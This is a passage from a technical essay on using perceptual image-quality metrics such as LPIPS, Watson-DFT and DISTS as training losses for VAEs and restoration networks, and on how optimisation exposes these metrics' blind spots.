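- Losses based on deep features usually need regularisation, especially an added squared error, and these VAEs had none in the image loss.
- Watson's model has a stronger inductive bias towards human vision. It starts from what experiments have shown about visibility, so it should extrapolate more as people do.

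A VAE is a demanding test of any metric because its training loss rewards exploiting the metric's blind spots. Everything the code records about an image tends to increase the Kullback-Leibler term in that loss, so if the metric barely penalises the loss of some detail, the encoder can lower the total by leaving that detail out. The decoder then has to fill the gap, and the metric determines which fillings add little to the loss. Czolbe and colleagues made a similar point to their reviewers, comparing the VAE to the adversary in a generative adversarial network, which is trained to find weaknesses in its opponent.

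The experiment can't separate the four claims, because Watson-DFT differs from LPIPS in several ways at once. It has fewer parameters, a different formula and no training in object recognition, and it also benefited from the randomly moving grid. VGG has a fixed grid, because it repeatedly shrinks its feature maps by merging two-by-two squares of positions. That grid may have contributed to the grid-like artefacts in the faces, and random shifts might have reduced them, but Czolbe and colleagues used the shifts only with Watson's distance.

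### The reviewers' objections

Czolbe and colleagues published the experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that makes its reviews public. All three reviewers eventually supported the paper, but they were uneasy about the evidence. The only numerical measure of quality was agreement with human judgements on BAPPS, and LPIPS scored highest. One reviewer trusted the visible difference in the images more than the benchmark, but still asked for a user study comparing the generated faces. Another suggested automatic quality scores.

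Czolbe and colleagues answered that a fair automatic score was hard to find, since one based on LPIPS would favour models trained with it. They thought the differences were too obvious to need a user study. According to the meta-review, which explains the decision to accept the paper, the concern about numerical measures was justified but the images were convincing enough.

The answer about user studies is reasonable for unrecognisable digits but weaker for the faces, where LPIPS-VGG gave more detail and Watson-DFT gave fewer artefacts. People could disagree about which they prefer, and only a user study could measure how often.

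#### Cleaner faces from the same kind of network

A second objection was that Czolbe and colleagues might have stopped training too early. A reviewer suspected this because the images from an earlier experiment did not show the warping seen in the 2020 images. In *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016) had trained VAEs on the same collection of faces, at the same size, with VGG features as the only reconstruction loss. They reported clear eyes, noses and teeth when they used the early and middle layers. Deeper layers gave more realistic hair, but the images were blurrier and the colours sometimes changed.

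They replied that Hou and colleagues had used fixed weights, whereas LPIPS fits its weights to human judgements. BAPPS is large but covers only a small share of the possible distortions, so the fitted weights could suit those distortions but still permit warping. The reviewer accepted this and withdrew the objection.

The reply is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because Czolbe and colleagues report no VAE trained on uncalibrated LPIPS. Hou and colleagues' loss also differs from LPIPS in more than its weights. It takes the squared difference of the raw features, so it penalises changes in the overall strength of the response, which LPIPS discards. They used a deeper version of VGG and only three layers at a time. Any of these choices could have helped. The faces they generated do at least show that a VAE can produce reasonable images when trained with a deep-feature loss and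 no pixel term.

#### The likeness to Adaptive-Loss

The most serious objection concerned originality. Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, had already improved VAE faces by measuring errors in DCT coefficients instead of pixels. Barron first divides each error by a scale $c$. With $u$ for the result and $b$ for the distance between $\alpha$ and 2, the loss is

$$f=\frac{b}{\alpha}\left[\left(1+\frac{u^{2}}{b}\right)^{\alpha/2}-1\right] ,$$

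where $\alpha$ determines how heavily large errors count. The formula has gaps at $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=0$, which Barron fills with its limits. At $\alpha=2$ it is half the squared error, at $\alpha=1$ it is close to the absolute error for large errors, and at $\alpha=0$ it grows only logarithmically. If an error doubles from ten to twenty times the scale, the loss rises from 50 to 200 in the first case, from about 9 to 19 in the second and from about 3.9 to 5.3 in the third.

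Barron learns $\alpha$ and $c$ separately for every coefficient during training. Minimising $f$ alone would push $\alpha$ as low as possible, because lowering $\alpha$ reduces the loss for every error. Barron therefore turns the loss into a probability distribution and minimises the negative log-probability of the true image. Lowering $\alpha$ then reduces the loss for large errors but increases it for small ones, so training has to balance the two.

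On celebA, the flexible loss gave sharper faces than the usual normal distribution. It also raised a lower bound on the log-probability of unseen images, from 31,837 to 32,806 with DCT coefficients and from 8,662 to 10,240 with ordinary pixels. Switching from pixels to DCT coefficients, along with a change of colour space, raised the bound much more than the flexible loss did. Some of Watson-DFT's advantage over pixel losses may likewise come from working with frequencies.

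Czolbe and colleagues hadn't known of Barron's paper. They pointed out that Barron's method transforms the whole image at once, while theirs uses blocks and compares phases. Barron's method also learns its parameters during image generation, without human judgements. They ran Barron's code and found that it worked well but clearly less well than Watson-DFT, and the reviewer raised Czolbe and colleagues' score.

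The reviewer had described Adaptive-Loss as something like Watson-DFT with many components removed, so the comparison partly makes up for the lack of a systematic test of those components. Czolbe and colleagues also told the reviewers that an earlier version of their metric, which used the DCT instead of the Fourier transform, had done significantly worse in all tasks. Separating amplitude from phase therefore seems to account for a good part of the gain.

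Adaptive-Loss also complicates the argument from flexibility, because it worked reasonably well with more than eighty times as many parameters as Watson-DFT. It has one $\alpha$ per coefficient, or 12,288 for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Barron fits these values to the images being generated rather than to human judgements of other images, so this kind of flexibility may carry different risks.

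### Limits of the design

Czolbe and colleagues, who designed Watson-DFT, also judged the generated images. They chose an important setting, the weight of the reconstruction term relative to the Kullback-Leibler term, separately for each loss by inspecting the results. The values were between $e^{-12}$ and $e^{1}$, a range of more than 400,000 to one.

Each metric's weight had to be tuned separately because the metrics have very different scales, but the weight also affects how much detail survives in an image. The smooth faces from Watson-DFT and the detailed ones from LPIPS-VGG may therefore partly reflect different choices of weight. When a reviewer asked for a comparison with squared error on digits, Czolbe and colleagues replied that squared error differed little from SSIM and that the quality of the tuning often mattered more. Even so, tuning is unlikely to explain the unrecognisable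 digits.

The conclusion is also limited because every LPIPS run used LPIPS as the only image loss. Adding the pixel term that engineers often include would have been a simple test of the claim about missing regularisation.

One reviewer called the MNIST digits a contrived test for deep losses, because white pen strokes on black have quite different statistics from photographs. Both the backbones and the calibration weights were trained on photographs, so a bad result on MNIST could mean that LPIPS performs badly on unfamiliar images, on the unfamiliar errors of a VAE, or on both. Watson-DFT's parameters were also fitted to photographs, yet it worked well on the digits, which is good evidence that it transfers better to new kinds of image. The faces are a better test of unfamiliar errors because they are photographs, and the case against LPIPS is weaker there.

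### Later uses of Watson's loss

The closest thing to an independent replication comes from watermarking research. *The Stable Signature* (2023) describes how to adjust an image generator's decoder so that every image it produces carries a hidden message. One term in the training loss makes the message readable, and another keeps the image close to what the original decoder would have produced. For the second term, the paper compares squared error, LPIPS, LPIPS combined with squared error, Watson-DFT, and Watson-VGG, a related loss from Czolbe and colleagues that uses VGG features. It weights the terms so that the message is about equally readable in each case.

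Watson-VGG, the version of Watson's loss that uses deep features, gave the "most eye-pleasing results". LPIPS came a close second, so it worked well here on its own. Squared error gave blurry images with more artefacts, even though it scored better on a standard pixel-based measure. This comparison too relied on looking at examples.

But the task was much easier than training a VAE from scratch. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which describes the same method, reports training for 100 steps of four images each, or about a minute on one graphics card. The decoder already produces good images at the start, and the loss compares its new output with its old output. In so few steps, the decoder is unlikely to start producing the strange images where a metric might fail. The result is compatible with the 2020 failure and suggests that the starting point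 and length of training matter as well as the metric.

*LVMark* (2024) similarly uses the Watson-VGG loss, chosen for its resistance to artefacts, to watermark generated video. It still adds an absolute pixel error, weighted towards the patches with the largest errors, to suppress local artefacts.

More recently, *RePack then Refine* (Dong, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) used Watson's loss in training a decoder to rebuild images from the compressed features of a large vision network. The full loss combines absolute pixel error, LPIPS (weight 0.2), an adversarial term (0.5), Watson's loss (0.005) and another frequency-based loss (0.05). The terms have different scales, so these weights don't show how much each one contributes. Adding the two frequency-based losses reduced the distance between the statistics of rebuilt and real images from 0.8789 to 0.8295. Dong and colleagues give no figure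 for Watson's loss without the other frequency-based loss.

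## What people prefer when metrics train restoration networks

The VAE experiment covered one kind of generator, and the people who judged its images had designed one of the losses. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test with outside viewers, reported in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*. They trained networks to restore damaged photographs instead of generating new ones, and LPIPS was one of the two best losses.

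### Eleven metrics and four tasks

Ding and colleagues screened 17 candidate metrics by testing whether minimising each one leads back to the reference image. They chose ten and added absolute pixel error as a baseline. Two of the ten, LPIPS and DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity), compare VGG features. The LPIPS version is the same as LPIPS-VGG in the VAE experiment, and DISTS was designed by the same researchers.

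DISTS takes the two factors of the SSIM formula and applies them to whole feature maps instead of small windows of pixels:

$$\text{DISTS}(x,y)=1-\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\alpha_{ij}\,l(\tilde{x}_{ij},\tilde{y}_{ij})+\beta_{ij}\,s(\tilde{x}_{ij},\tilde{y}_{ij})\Bigr) .$$

Here $\tilde{x}_{ij}$ is the map for channel $j$ of layer $i$, and the image counts as layer 0. The factor $l$ compares a channel's average response in the two images, and $s$ compares how the responses vary together from position to position. Suppose a network replaces one patch of grass with another. A channel that responds to thin upright lines has about the same average in both, so $l$ stays near 1 even though the blades are in different places. LPIPS compares the images position by position, so it penalises the swap. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting DISTS to human quality ratings and to examples of swapped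 texture.

The four tasks were removing strong random noise, removing motion blur, enlarging an image fourfold in each direction (super-resolution) and compressing an image to at most 0.25 bits per pixel, about a hundredth of its uncompressed size. Ding and colleagues trained every network in two stages on patches of 192 by 192 pixels. The first stage minimised absolute pixel error, and the second fine-tuned the network on a single metric. They included the first stage because some metrics work only from a reasonable starting point, the VGG-based ones converge much faster from one, and it let them see what each metric adds to plain pixel error.

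Training one network with each of eleven metrics on each of four tasks produced 44 networks. For 20 test photographs, 25 viewers saw the outputs of two networks on either side of the original and chose the output with better quality. They had unlimited time and could zoom in. At least five people judged each of the 4,400 pairs.

A standard statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, turned these choices into a score $\mu$ for each network, such that the chance of a viewer preferring network $i$ to network $j$ is

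$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\mu_i}}{e^{\mu_i}+e^{\mu_j}} .$$

A lead of 1 means that viewers choose the better network about 73% of the time.

### How viewers ranked the networks

The networks trained on DISTS or LPIPS ranked in the top two for deblurring, super-resolution and compression. DISTS was significantly better than LPIPS only in super-resolution. In denoising, the networks trained on MS-SSIM (the multi-scale version of SSIM) or absolute pixel error ranked above both.

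Training on MS-SSIM brought no significant gain over absolute pixel error on any task, although MS-SSIM predicts quality ratings far better. Viewers in Snell and colleagues' study had clearly preferred VAEs trained on MS-SSIM, but the comparison was with VAEs trained on pixel error from the start. Absolute pixel error also worked better as a loss than many of the more sophisticated metrics. On TID2013, the large rating dataset, VSI, which gives more weight to eye-catching regions, had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, while LPIPS had only 0.67. Yet networks trained on LPIPS did better than those trained on VSI on three of the four tasks.

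Ding and colleagues attribute the exception to differences between the tasks. A denoising network has to separate the picture from the noise, and a slightly smooth result is usually acceptable. The other three tasks start from an input that has lost information, so the network has to fill in plausible detail. LPIPS and DISTS are sensitive to fine texture and reward such detail. This sensitivity is a weakness in denoising, because the metrics can score leftover noise as texture.

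### First place under the metric used for training

A bad result could mean that training had failed. To check this, Ding and colleagues scored all eleven networks for each task with all eleven metrics. A network trained properly on a metric should come first under that metric, and 43 of the 44 did. The exception, a deblurring network trained on absolute pixel error, came second. Poor optimisation therefore does not explain the poor images, which scored well on the metrics used to train the networks.

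The same check shows why such scores are a weak guide to quality. With few exceptions, each metric gave its best score on a task to a different network, so most metrics could not match the viewers' first choice. Across the full ranking of eleven networks, LPIPS had a rank correlation with viewers of between 0.71 and 0.86. DISTS had a correlation of 0.78 or higher on three tasks but only 0.35 on denoising. None of the other nine metrics exceeded 0.60 on any task.

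Some of this disagreement comes from the experiment's design, since each metric favours the network trained on it. But that can't explain most of it. If a metric ranked the ten other networks exactly as people did and moved only its own from last place to first, the correlation would still be 0.5. For the nine weaker metrics, 33 of the 36 correlations were below that, so these metrics must have misranked other networks too, perhaps including those trained on metrics of similar design.

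*Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports agreement scores on both these images and BAPPS, along with human scores, so the two sets can be compared. These are the percentages for super-resolution.

| Metric | BAPPS | Networks trained on the eleven metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 64.2 | 61.2 |
| MS-SSIM | 63.8 | 65.5 |
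| FSIM | 66.0 | 52.5 |
| VSI | 66.8 | 48.7 |
| GMSD | 67.6 | 46.9 |
| DISTS | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| LPIPS | 70.5 | 76.8 |
| Human score | 73.4 | 83.3 |

People agreed with each other more often on the new images, so these pairs were easier to judge. But FSIM, VSI and GMSD, which had predicted people's choices much better than squared error, now did about as well as guessing. This problem didn't show up on BAPPS because its images came from algorithms that hadn't minimised these metrics. The new images also included outputs from networks trained on LPIPS, yet LPIPS predicted people's choices better than before.

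### Artefacts by metric

The kinds of damage differed from metric to metric, and some of them don't occur in the usual rating datasets.

| Metric used as the loss | What it compares | Typical artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute pixel error, MS-SSIM | Pixels, or local structure at several scales | Blur |
| NLPD | Local brightness and contrast, after a simple model of early vision | Blur, and a red tint in compression |
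| CW-SSIM | Wavelet patterns, with tolerance for small shifts | Blur, and repeating patterns in compression |
| FSIM, VSI, GMSD | Largely the strength of edges | Ringing (ripples beside edges), and dark images from GMSD |
| MAD | Simple statistics of filter responses | White dots |
| VIF | An estimate of how much information survives | Exaggerated contrast, and faded colours in compression |
| LPIPS, DISTS | VGG features | Leftover noise in smooth areas after denoising |

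Blur has the same cause as the flat grey in the stripes example. Ringing appears because FSIM, VSI and GMSD depend so heavily on edge strength that a network can lower the loss by adding ripples with similar edge statistics. GMSD's last step also takes the standard deviation of the local differences across the image, so an image that is equally wrong everywhere scores zero, which is a perfect score.

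VIF can give an image a better score than the original because it counts added contrast as an improvement. A network trained on it keeps raising the contrast beyond what viewers like. Ding and colleagues caution that which artefacts appear also depends on the network, its starting point and the training method.

### Why LPIPS worked here and failed in the VAE

Both studies used LPIPS-VGG with the same calibration weights, and neither included a pixel term in the loss while using it. Training with the metric produced unrecognisable digits and grid-like artefacts in one study and some of the best images in the other. The metric's capacity and inductive bias therefore can't cause the failure on their own. At least one of the several differences in training conditions must contribute.

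The restoration networks had already learned to minimise pixel error, so training with LPIPS only had to improve images that were roughly right, whereas the VAEs started from random weights. But a pretrained network can still drift towards strange images if the loss rewards them, and the second stage left plenty of time for that. It could last 500,000 steps, compared with 100 for the watermarking decoder in *The Stable Signature*.

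The damaged input also determines most of the output. A blurred photograph still shows where everything is and what colour it has, and the denoising network only estimates the noise, which is then subtracted from the input. A VAE's decoder, by contrast, receives only a short code, and training favours an encoder that leaves out whatever barely affects the metric.

Compression is the most informative of the four tasks here because it too uses an encoder, a code and a decoder. Compression systems normally penalize the length of the code, which plays a similar role to the Kullback-Leibler term in a VAE. Ding and colleagues left this penalty out and instead capped the code at 9,216 bits for each 192-pixel patch, so the encoder gained nothing by discarding detail. LPIPS did well. Rebuilding an image from a code therefore does not by itself make the metric fail, at least after pixel pretraining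 and without pressure to shorten the code.

Patch size is a less convincing explanation. The restoration patches had nine times as many pixels as the VAE's faces, but LPIPS learned its weights from 64-by-64-pixel patches, the same size as those faces.

Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Ding and colleagues also didn't test Watson-DFT. The closest of their eleven metrics is NLPD, which also imitates early vision and whose parameters don't come from human judgements. Networks trained with NLPD did worse than those trained with LPIPS on three tasks, but unlike Watson-DFT, NLPD doesn't treat amplitude and phase separately. LPIPS and DISTS were the best overall of the losses tested, but Watson-DFT might have outperformed them on these tasks.

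### A-DISTS and recent super-resolution

DISTS averages texture over the whole image, which suits a photograph that is all texture, such as one of gravel. Most photographs mix textured surfaces with objects whose outlines must stay in place, so in 2021 Ding and colleagues introduced A-DISTS, which adjusts its tolerance for rearranged texture region by region.

It does this with a single statistic, the variance of the feature responses in a small window divided by their mean. This ratio is low for texture, which is fairly even, and high for an isolated edge. A formula fitted to 5,000 hand-labelled patches converts the ratio into a probability $p$ that the window contains texture. The local similarity is then $p\,l+(1-p)\,s$, where $l$ and $s$ are the same two factors as in DISTS. For training, $p$ comes from the reference image alone, so a network can't lower its loss by making its output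 look more like texture.

Ding and colleagues trained super-resolution networks with five losses, again starting from a network trained on absolute pixel error. Twenty people then compared the results on 200 pairs for which the metrics indicated large differences. Choosing pairs this way prevents hand-picking but may exaggerate the gaps.

| Loss | Score from viewers' choices |
|---|---|
| Absolute pixel error | −1.524 |
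| MS-SSIM | −1.453 |
| LPIPS | 0.762 |
| DISTS | 0.980 |
| A-DISTS | 1.095 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, viewers would choose LPIPS over absolute pixel error about 91% of the time, but A-DISTS over DISTS only 53% of the time. The preference for LPIPS confirms the earlier result with a different network, but the 53% figure is weak evidence that A-DISTS is better than DISTS. Still, A-DISTS did at least as well without using any human quality ratings, so a loss built on VGG features doesn't seem to need weights fitted to them.

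More recent systems often start from a large pretrained image generator and add an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell restored images from real ones. Wu, Dong and Wei (2026) report in *TUDSR* that LPIPS can introduce artefacts in this setting, citing other studies and their own experiments. They instead use DISTS on both the images and maps of their edges, together with an adversarial term and absolute pixel error.

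Wu and colleagues show no comparison between networks trained with LPIPS and with DISTS, so this is more a practitioners' report than a test. On one benchmark of real photographs, their system ranked ninth of ten on LPIPS but first on six of the eight other automatic measures. Either its images differed more from the originals than other systems' images did, or LPIPS scores understated their quality, and automatic scores can't show which explanation is right.

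### When the loss and the evaluation share features

Scoring a network with the metric it was trained on biases the evaluation. This bias is easier to overlook when the loss and the evaluation use different metrics built on similar features.

Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (*Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, 2022) demonstrated this with a small network that alters a photograph before JPEG compression. They trained one version for each metric, so that the compressed result would score better against the original photograph. When 531 people compared the results with ordinary JPEG images, they chose the altered image in 32.2% of cases, while LPIPS ranked it higher in 90.0%. For DISTS, the figures were 22.4% and 73.8%.

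Most other metrics detected the damage, but DISTS did not detect it in images tuned to LPIPS. Siniukov and colleagues suggest this may be because the two metrics have a similar structure, since both use VGG. Squared pixel error and SSIM detected the tuning best, even though they generally predict people's judgements less well. These results also weaken some evidence for DISTS as a loss. When Ding and colleagues used it to fine-tune an existing deblurring network, the network's average DISTS distance fell from 0.22 to 0.18, but this is expected after training on DISTS. The only other evidence of improvement was a pair of example images.

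For image generators, the usual score is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It compares two sets of images instead of two individual ones. A recognition network called Inception computes features for thousands of real and generated images, and the score is the distance between the two clouds of features, treated as bell curves:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right) .$$

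Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe the spread of those features. Inception and the backbones of LPIPS all learned to recognise objects by training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

This overlap was one reason why Song and Dhariwal (2023), in *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models*, stopped using LPIPS to train consistency models, which turn noise into an image in a single step. The other was the cost of running an extra network. They replaced it with a formula on pixels, the Pseudo-Huber loss:

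$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\lVert x-y\rVert_2^2+c^2}-c .$$

The pseudo-Huber loss behaves like squared error for small differences and grows only in proportion to large ones, so a few bad images disturb training less. At first, LPIPS gave better FID than squared error under the same improved training method. Pseudo-Huber overtook LPIPS once Song and Dhariwal also divided the path from noise to image into many more steps. Any bias in FID would have favoured LPIPS, which makes this result more convincing, but it doesn't show how much of LPIPS's earlier lead was real.

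Not every paper has made this replacement. *Directly Denoising Diffusion Models* (2024) puts LPIPS inside the same kind of square root to make it less sensitive to outliers, and still reports FID.

There is direct evidence that shared ImageNet training can distort FID. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) examines Projected FastGAN, a generator whose adversary used a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its FID was much better than its faces would suggest, as they tended to be lower in quality and less varied than those of an older generator, StyleGAN2. When the distance was recomputed with features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, StyleGAN2 scored much better than Projected FastGAN.

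Changing the features in this way is a useful check. *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (2023) repeats its FID comparison with a network trained without labels, and its gains remain. But *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that CLIP and similar networks, like Inception, learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people notice. Two scores can therefore agree because both miss the same flaw.

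In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (April 2026), Yang, Geng and colleagues used the Fréchet distance as a training loss. They fine-tuned the same generator in the feature spaces of several networks, and each version scored best in the space used to train it, much like the 43 restoration networks. Training on Inception features lowered FID from 3.31 to 0.81. Real photographs held back from the reference set score 1.68, so by this measure the generated images were better than real ones.

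Yang and colleagues judged that the version with the lowest FID didn't produce the best images. Training on SigLIP, a more recent network for images and text, raised FID to 7.71 but gave objects a more convincing structure. They also ran a study with human viewers, who preferred larger generators fine-tuned on three feature spaces at once to the same generators before fine-tuning. But viewers still preferred real photographs to images from the most successful generator, which had an FID of 0.77.

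## How minimising a metric exposes its blind spots

Ding and colleagues' restored images had ripples, white dots and exaggerated contrast, but scored well on the metrics used to train the networks that produced them. Training adjusts a network to produce images with the lowest (best) score, and the metric's mistakes help determine which images those are.

### Selection for favourable errors

Write the metric's distance for an image $y$ as $m(y)=t(y)+e(y)$, where $t$ is the true distance that people see and $e$ is the metric's error. A negative error means that the image looks worse than its score suggests. Among the images a generator can produce, let $y^*$ have the lowest score and $y_t$ the lowest true distance. Then $m(y^*)\le m(y_t)$, and rearranging gives

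$$t(y^*)-t(y_t)\;\le\; e(y_t)-e(y^*) .$$

The left side is how much worse the chosen image looks than the best available one. It can be large if $e(y^*)$ is strongly negative, so guaranteeing quality requires a limit on how negative the error can be for any image the generator can produce. A small average error on a test set doesn't provide this limit, because kinds of image that are rare or missing in the test set have little or no effect on the average.

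Even if a metric's errors are random, the image with the lowest score tends to be one whose distance the metric underestimates. Suppose many images look equally far from the reference, and the metric's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The lowest-scoring image out of 1,000 has an average error of about $-3.2\sigma$, and the lowest out of a million about $-4.9\sigma$.

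Gradient descent searches far more efficiently than drawing images at random. For small changes to a distorted image, the metric's error $e$ varies roughly linearly and falls fastest in one direction. A BAPPS patch has 12,288 values, so a random change typically moves the error only $1/\sqrt{12{,}288}$, or about 1/111, as much as an equally large change in that direction. Test distortions are like random changes in that nobody designed them around the metric's errors. But a training step follows the gradient of $m$, which includes the gradient of $e$.

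A toy case shows how far apart the two kinds of performance can be. Suppose images can differ from the reference in only two ways, $a$ and $b$, and people are equally sensitive to both:

$$t=a^2+b^2,\qquad m=a^2+0.0001\,b^2 .$$

In the test distortions, $a$ and $b$ vary independently around zero with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The metric ranks a pair of these distortions correctly by true distance about 99% of the time. The true distance averages 1.01 and the metric's error averages only −0.01, so the metric looks nearly perfect.

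Suppose a decoder leaves $b=5$. The true distance is 25, but the metric returns 0.0025. Training may also introduce this error. If a weight update lowers $a$ from 0.1 to 0 but raises $b$ from 0 to 5, the metric falls from 0.01 to 0.0025 while the true distance rises from 0.01 to 25.

The toy case also puts numbers on a VAE's incentive to leave out detail that the metric barely penalises. Suppose $b$ varies between images with a standard deviation of 5. For a normally distributed quantity, reducing the average squared error from 25 to $D$ adds at least $\tfrac12\ln(25/D)$ to the Kullback-Leibler term. If the metric gives $b^2$ the weight $w$, and $C$ again scales the reconstruction term, the part of the loss that depends on $b$ is

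$$C\,w\,D+\tfrac12\ln\frac{25}{D} ,$$

which is lowest at $D=1/(2Cw)$. If that value is 25 or more, the encoder does best to leave $b$ out altogether. With the true distance, where $w=1$, this happens only if $C$ is at most 0.02. With the toy metric, it happens for any $C$ up to 200. For all settings in between, a VAE trained on the true distance would record $b$, and one trained on the metric would discard it.

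### Two searches that break LPIPS

In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) searched LPIPS for blind spots of this kind and found them. They started from the requirement that a perceptual metric's distance be large when people see a large difference between two images, and small when people find them similar.

To break the first condition, they moved a photograph's pixel values as close as possible to those of an unrelated photograph, while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no greater than that of a slightly noisy copy. The resulting images looked very different from the originals. To break the second condition, they made the LPIPS distance as large as possible while allowing only a small squared pixel change. These images still looked almost the same as the originals.

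They ran both searches on LPIPS and on their own variant, E-LPIPS, which averages the distance over many random transformations of the two images. The table gives averages over 30 photographs.

| Metric | First search: pixel distance from the original (noisy copy = 1) | Second search: metric distance from the original (average between different photographs = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS-VGG | 16.2 | 3.12 |
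| LPIPS-Squeeze | 15.2 | 1.74 |
| E-LPIPS | 3.0 | 0.63 |

Under LPIPS-VGG, a barely visible change to a photograph could thus produce a distance three times as large as replacing it with a different photograph. The agreement scores did not reveal this difference between the metrics. In Kettunen and colleagues' tests on BAPPS, E-LPIPS scored 69.2%, between LPIPS-VGG at 68.7% and LPIPS-Squeeze at 70.1%.

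Breaking the first condition is the greater danger for a generator, because visible damage then adds little to the loss. Breaking the second makes some harmless differences add a great deal to the loss, so a generator may lose visible detail in avoiding them.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested the second condition on more metrics. They took 12,227 BAPPS triplets on which all the judges had agreed and altered the image that the metric rated closer to the reference, to try to reverse its ranking. They changed no pixel value by more than about 4 on the 0 to 255 scale and checked by eye that the changes were hard to see. Among the triplets that each metric had originally ranked correctly, the ranking reversed on 78% for LPIPS with AlexNet and 88% for LPIPS with VGG, compared with 54% for SSIM, 24% for squared error and 21% for DISTS. DISTS also compares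 VGG features, so a metric can use them without being as fragile as LPIPS.

Ghildyal and Liu also tested other metrics on alterations designed to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS. The strongest combination, which moved pixels and changed their values, reversed 34% of correct choices for Watson-DFT, 33% for E-LPIPS and 43% for LPIPS-VGG. Alterations designed for each metric would probably have reversed more. These figures give little reason to think that Watson-DFT produced better VAE images because it resists invisible changes, though they don't test whether it misses visible ones.

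### Flat directions around an image

Kettunen and colleagues suspected that both searches succeeded for the same reason, namely that LPIPS is extremely sensitive to some changes and almost insensitive to others. They tested this by measuring how the distance grows around a photograph $x$. For a small change $v$,

$$d(x,x+v)\approx\tfrac12\,v^{\top}Hv ,$$

where the matrix $H$, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the distance. There is no linear term because the distance is at its minimum when $v$ is zero. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $H$ belongs to a particular pattern of pixel changes, and adding that pattern with length $r$ costs $\tfrac12\lambda r^2$. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is called the condition number.

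The condition number, averaged over ten photographs, was about 112 million for LPIPS and 25,600 for E-LPIPS, compared with 1 for squared error and 10,000 for the toy metric. Kettunen and colleagues had to compute the LPIPS and E-LPIPS figures at 64 by 64 pixels, and with a simplified E-LPIPS, because the smallest eigenvalues are hard to estimate. Since the metric's value grows with the square of the size of a change, a change in LPIPS's flattest direction can be about 10,600 times as large as one in its steepest direction and still raise the value by the same amount. For E-LPIPS, the factor is 160.

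If an eigenvalue is close to zero, the gradient barely corrects an error in that direction. Plain gradient descent overshoots unless its steps are small enough for the steepest direction. With a step size of one over the largest eigenvalue, shrinking an error in the flattest direction to 37% of its size would take about 112 million steps, whereas Ding and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 500,000 steps. Optimisers that adapt their step sizes can be faster, but the metric's gradient in that direction remains tiny compared with that of any other term in the loss, such as the Kullback-Leibler term of a VAE.

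A flat direction in the metric is a fault only if people can see the change, and even a perfect model of human vision would have many flat directions. The curvature analysis alone therefore can't show that LPIPS is at fault, but the first search found changes that people see easily and LPIPS misses. The curvature analysis also covers only images very close to a good photograph, and a half-trained generator's output is usually much further away.

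Kettunen and colleagues ran another experiment that is closer to a generator's situation. They made ten copies of a photograph, each with different noise or a slightly different shift, and looked for the single image with the smallest total squared distance to all ten. As in the stripes example, minimising the ordinary pixel distance gives an average, which is too smooth or blurred. The image that minimised LPIPS looked even less like the copies, whereas the image that minimised E-LPIPS kept much of their appearance.

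### Metrics that reach zero away from the reference

In the extreme case, the metric is completely flat in some direction, and images other than the reference have distance zero. An injective metric rules this out, because its features differ for any two different images. Ding and colleagues call the alternative surjective, meaning that the metric maps images to a smaller space in which several of them share the same features. (In mathematics, a surjective function is only one that reaches every possible output, but the sharing is what matters here.)

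A recovery test used to screen 17 candidate metrics started from pure noise or a JPEG-compressed copy of an image and adjusted the pixels to reduce the distance to the original. The final score was always much better than the initial one. Injective metrics, including DISTS, MS-SSIM, NLPD and PAMSE (a variant of squared error), recovered the original. Many of the other metrics produced an image that looked worse than the starting image, often with artefacts typical of that metric.

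Hand-built metrics failed too. Twelve of the 17 metrics were hand-built formulas, and several of these, including FSIM, VSI, GMSD, CW-SSIM and MAD, were sensitive to the starting image. GMSD also discards information about local brightness that viewers need. Among the learned metrics, GTI-CNN ignores small geometric changes by shrinking its feature maps four times and setting negative responses to zero, but this also removes details that matter to people.

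Minimising the surjective metrics also recovered more of the picture when it started from the JPEG copy, which already had roughly the right brightness everywhere, than when it started from noise. This somewhat supports the idea that pretraining on pixel error helped LPIPS work in the restoration networks. Ding and colleagues conclude that surjective metrics remain useful for monitoring quality or tuning a program's settings, as long as the range of possible images is small and well controlled.

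But injectivity is a weak guarantee. The toy metric is injective, since its distance is zero only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero, yet $b=5$ adds almost nothing to that distance. DISTS is injective because it compares the pixels as well as the VGG features, but any positive weight on the pixels, however small, would make it injective.

### Making images to compare metrics

Researchers proposed testing metrics on purpose-made images before LPIPS existed. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) argued that no fixed collection can cover the space of images, since just making each of $N$ pixels either brighter or darker gives $2^N$ combinations. They proposed using two metrics to generate the test images instead. Starting from a distorted image, a program holds one metric's score fixed and changes the pixels to make the other metric's score as good as possible,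 then as bad as possible. If people can easily see which of the two resulting images is better, the metric with the fixed score fails to capture an important difference. The program then swaps the metrics and repeats the procedure.

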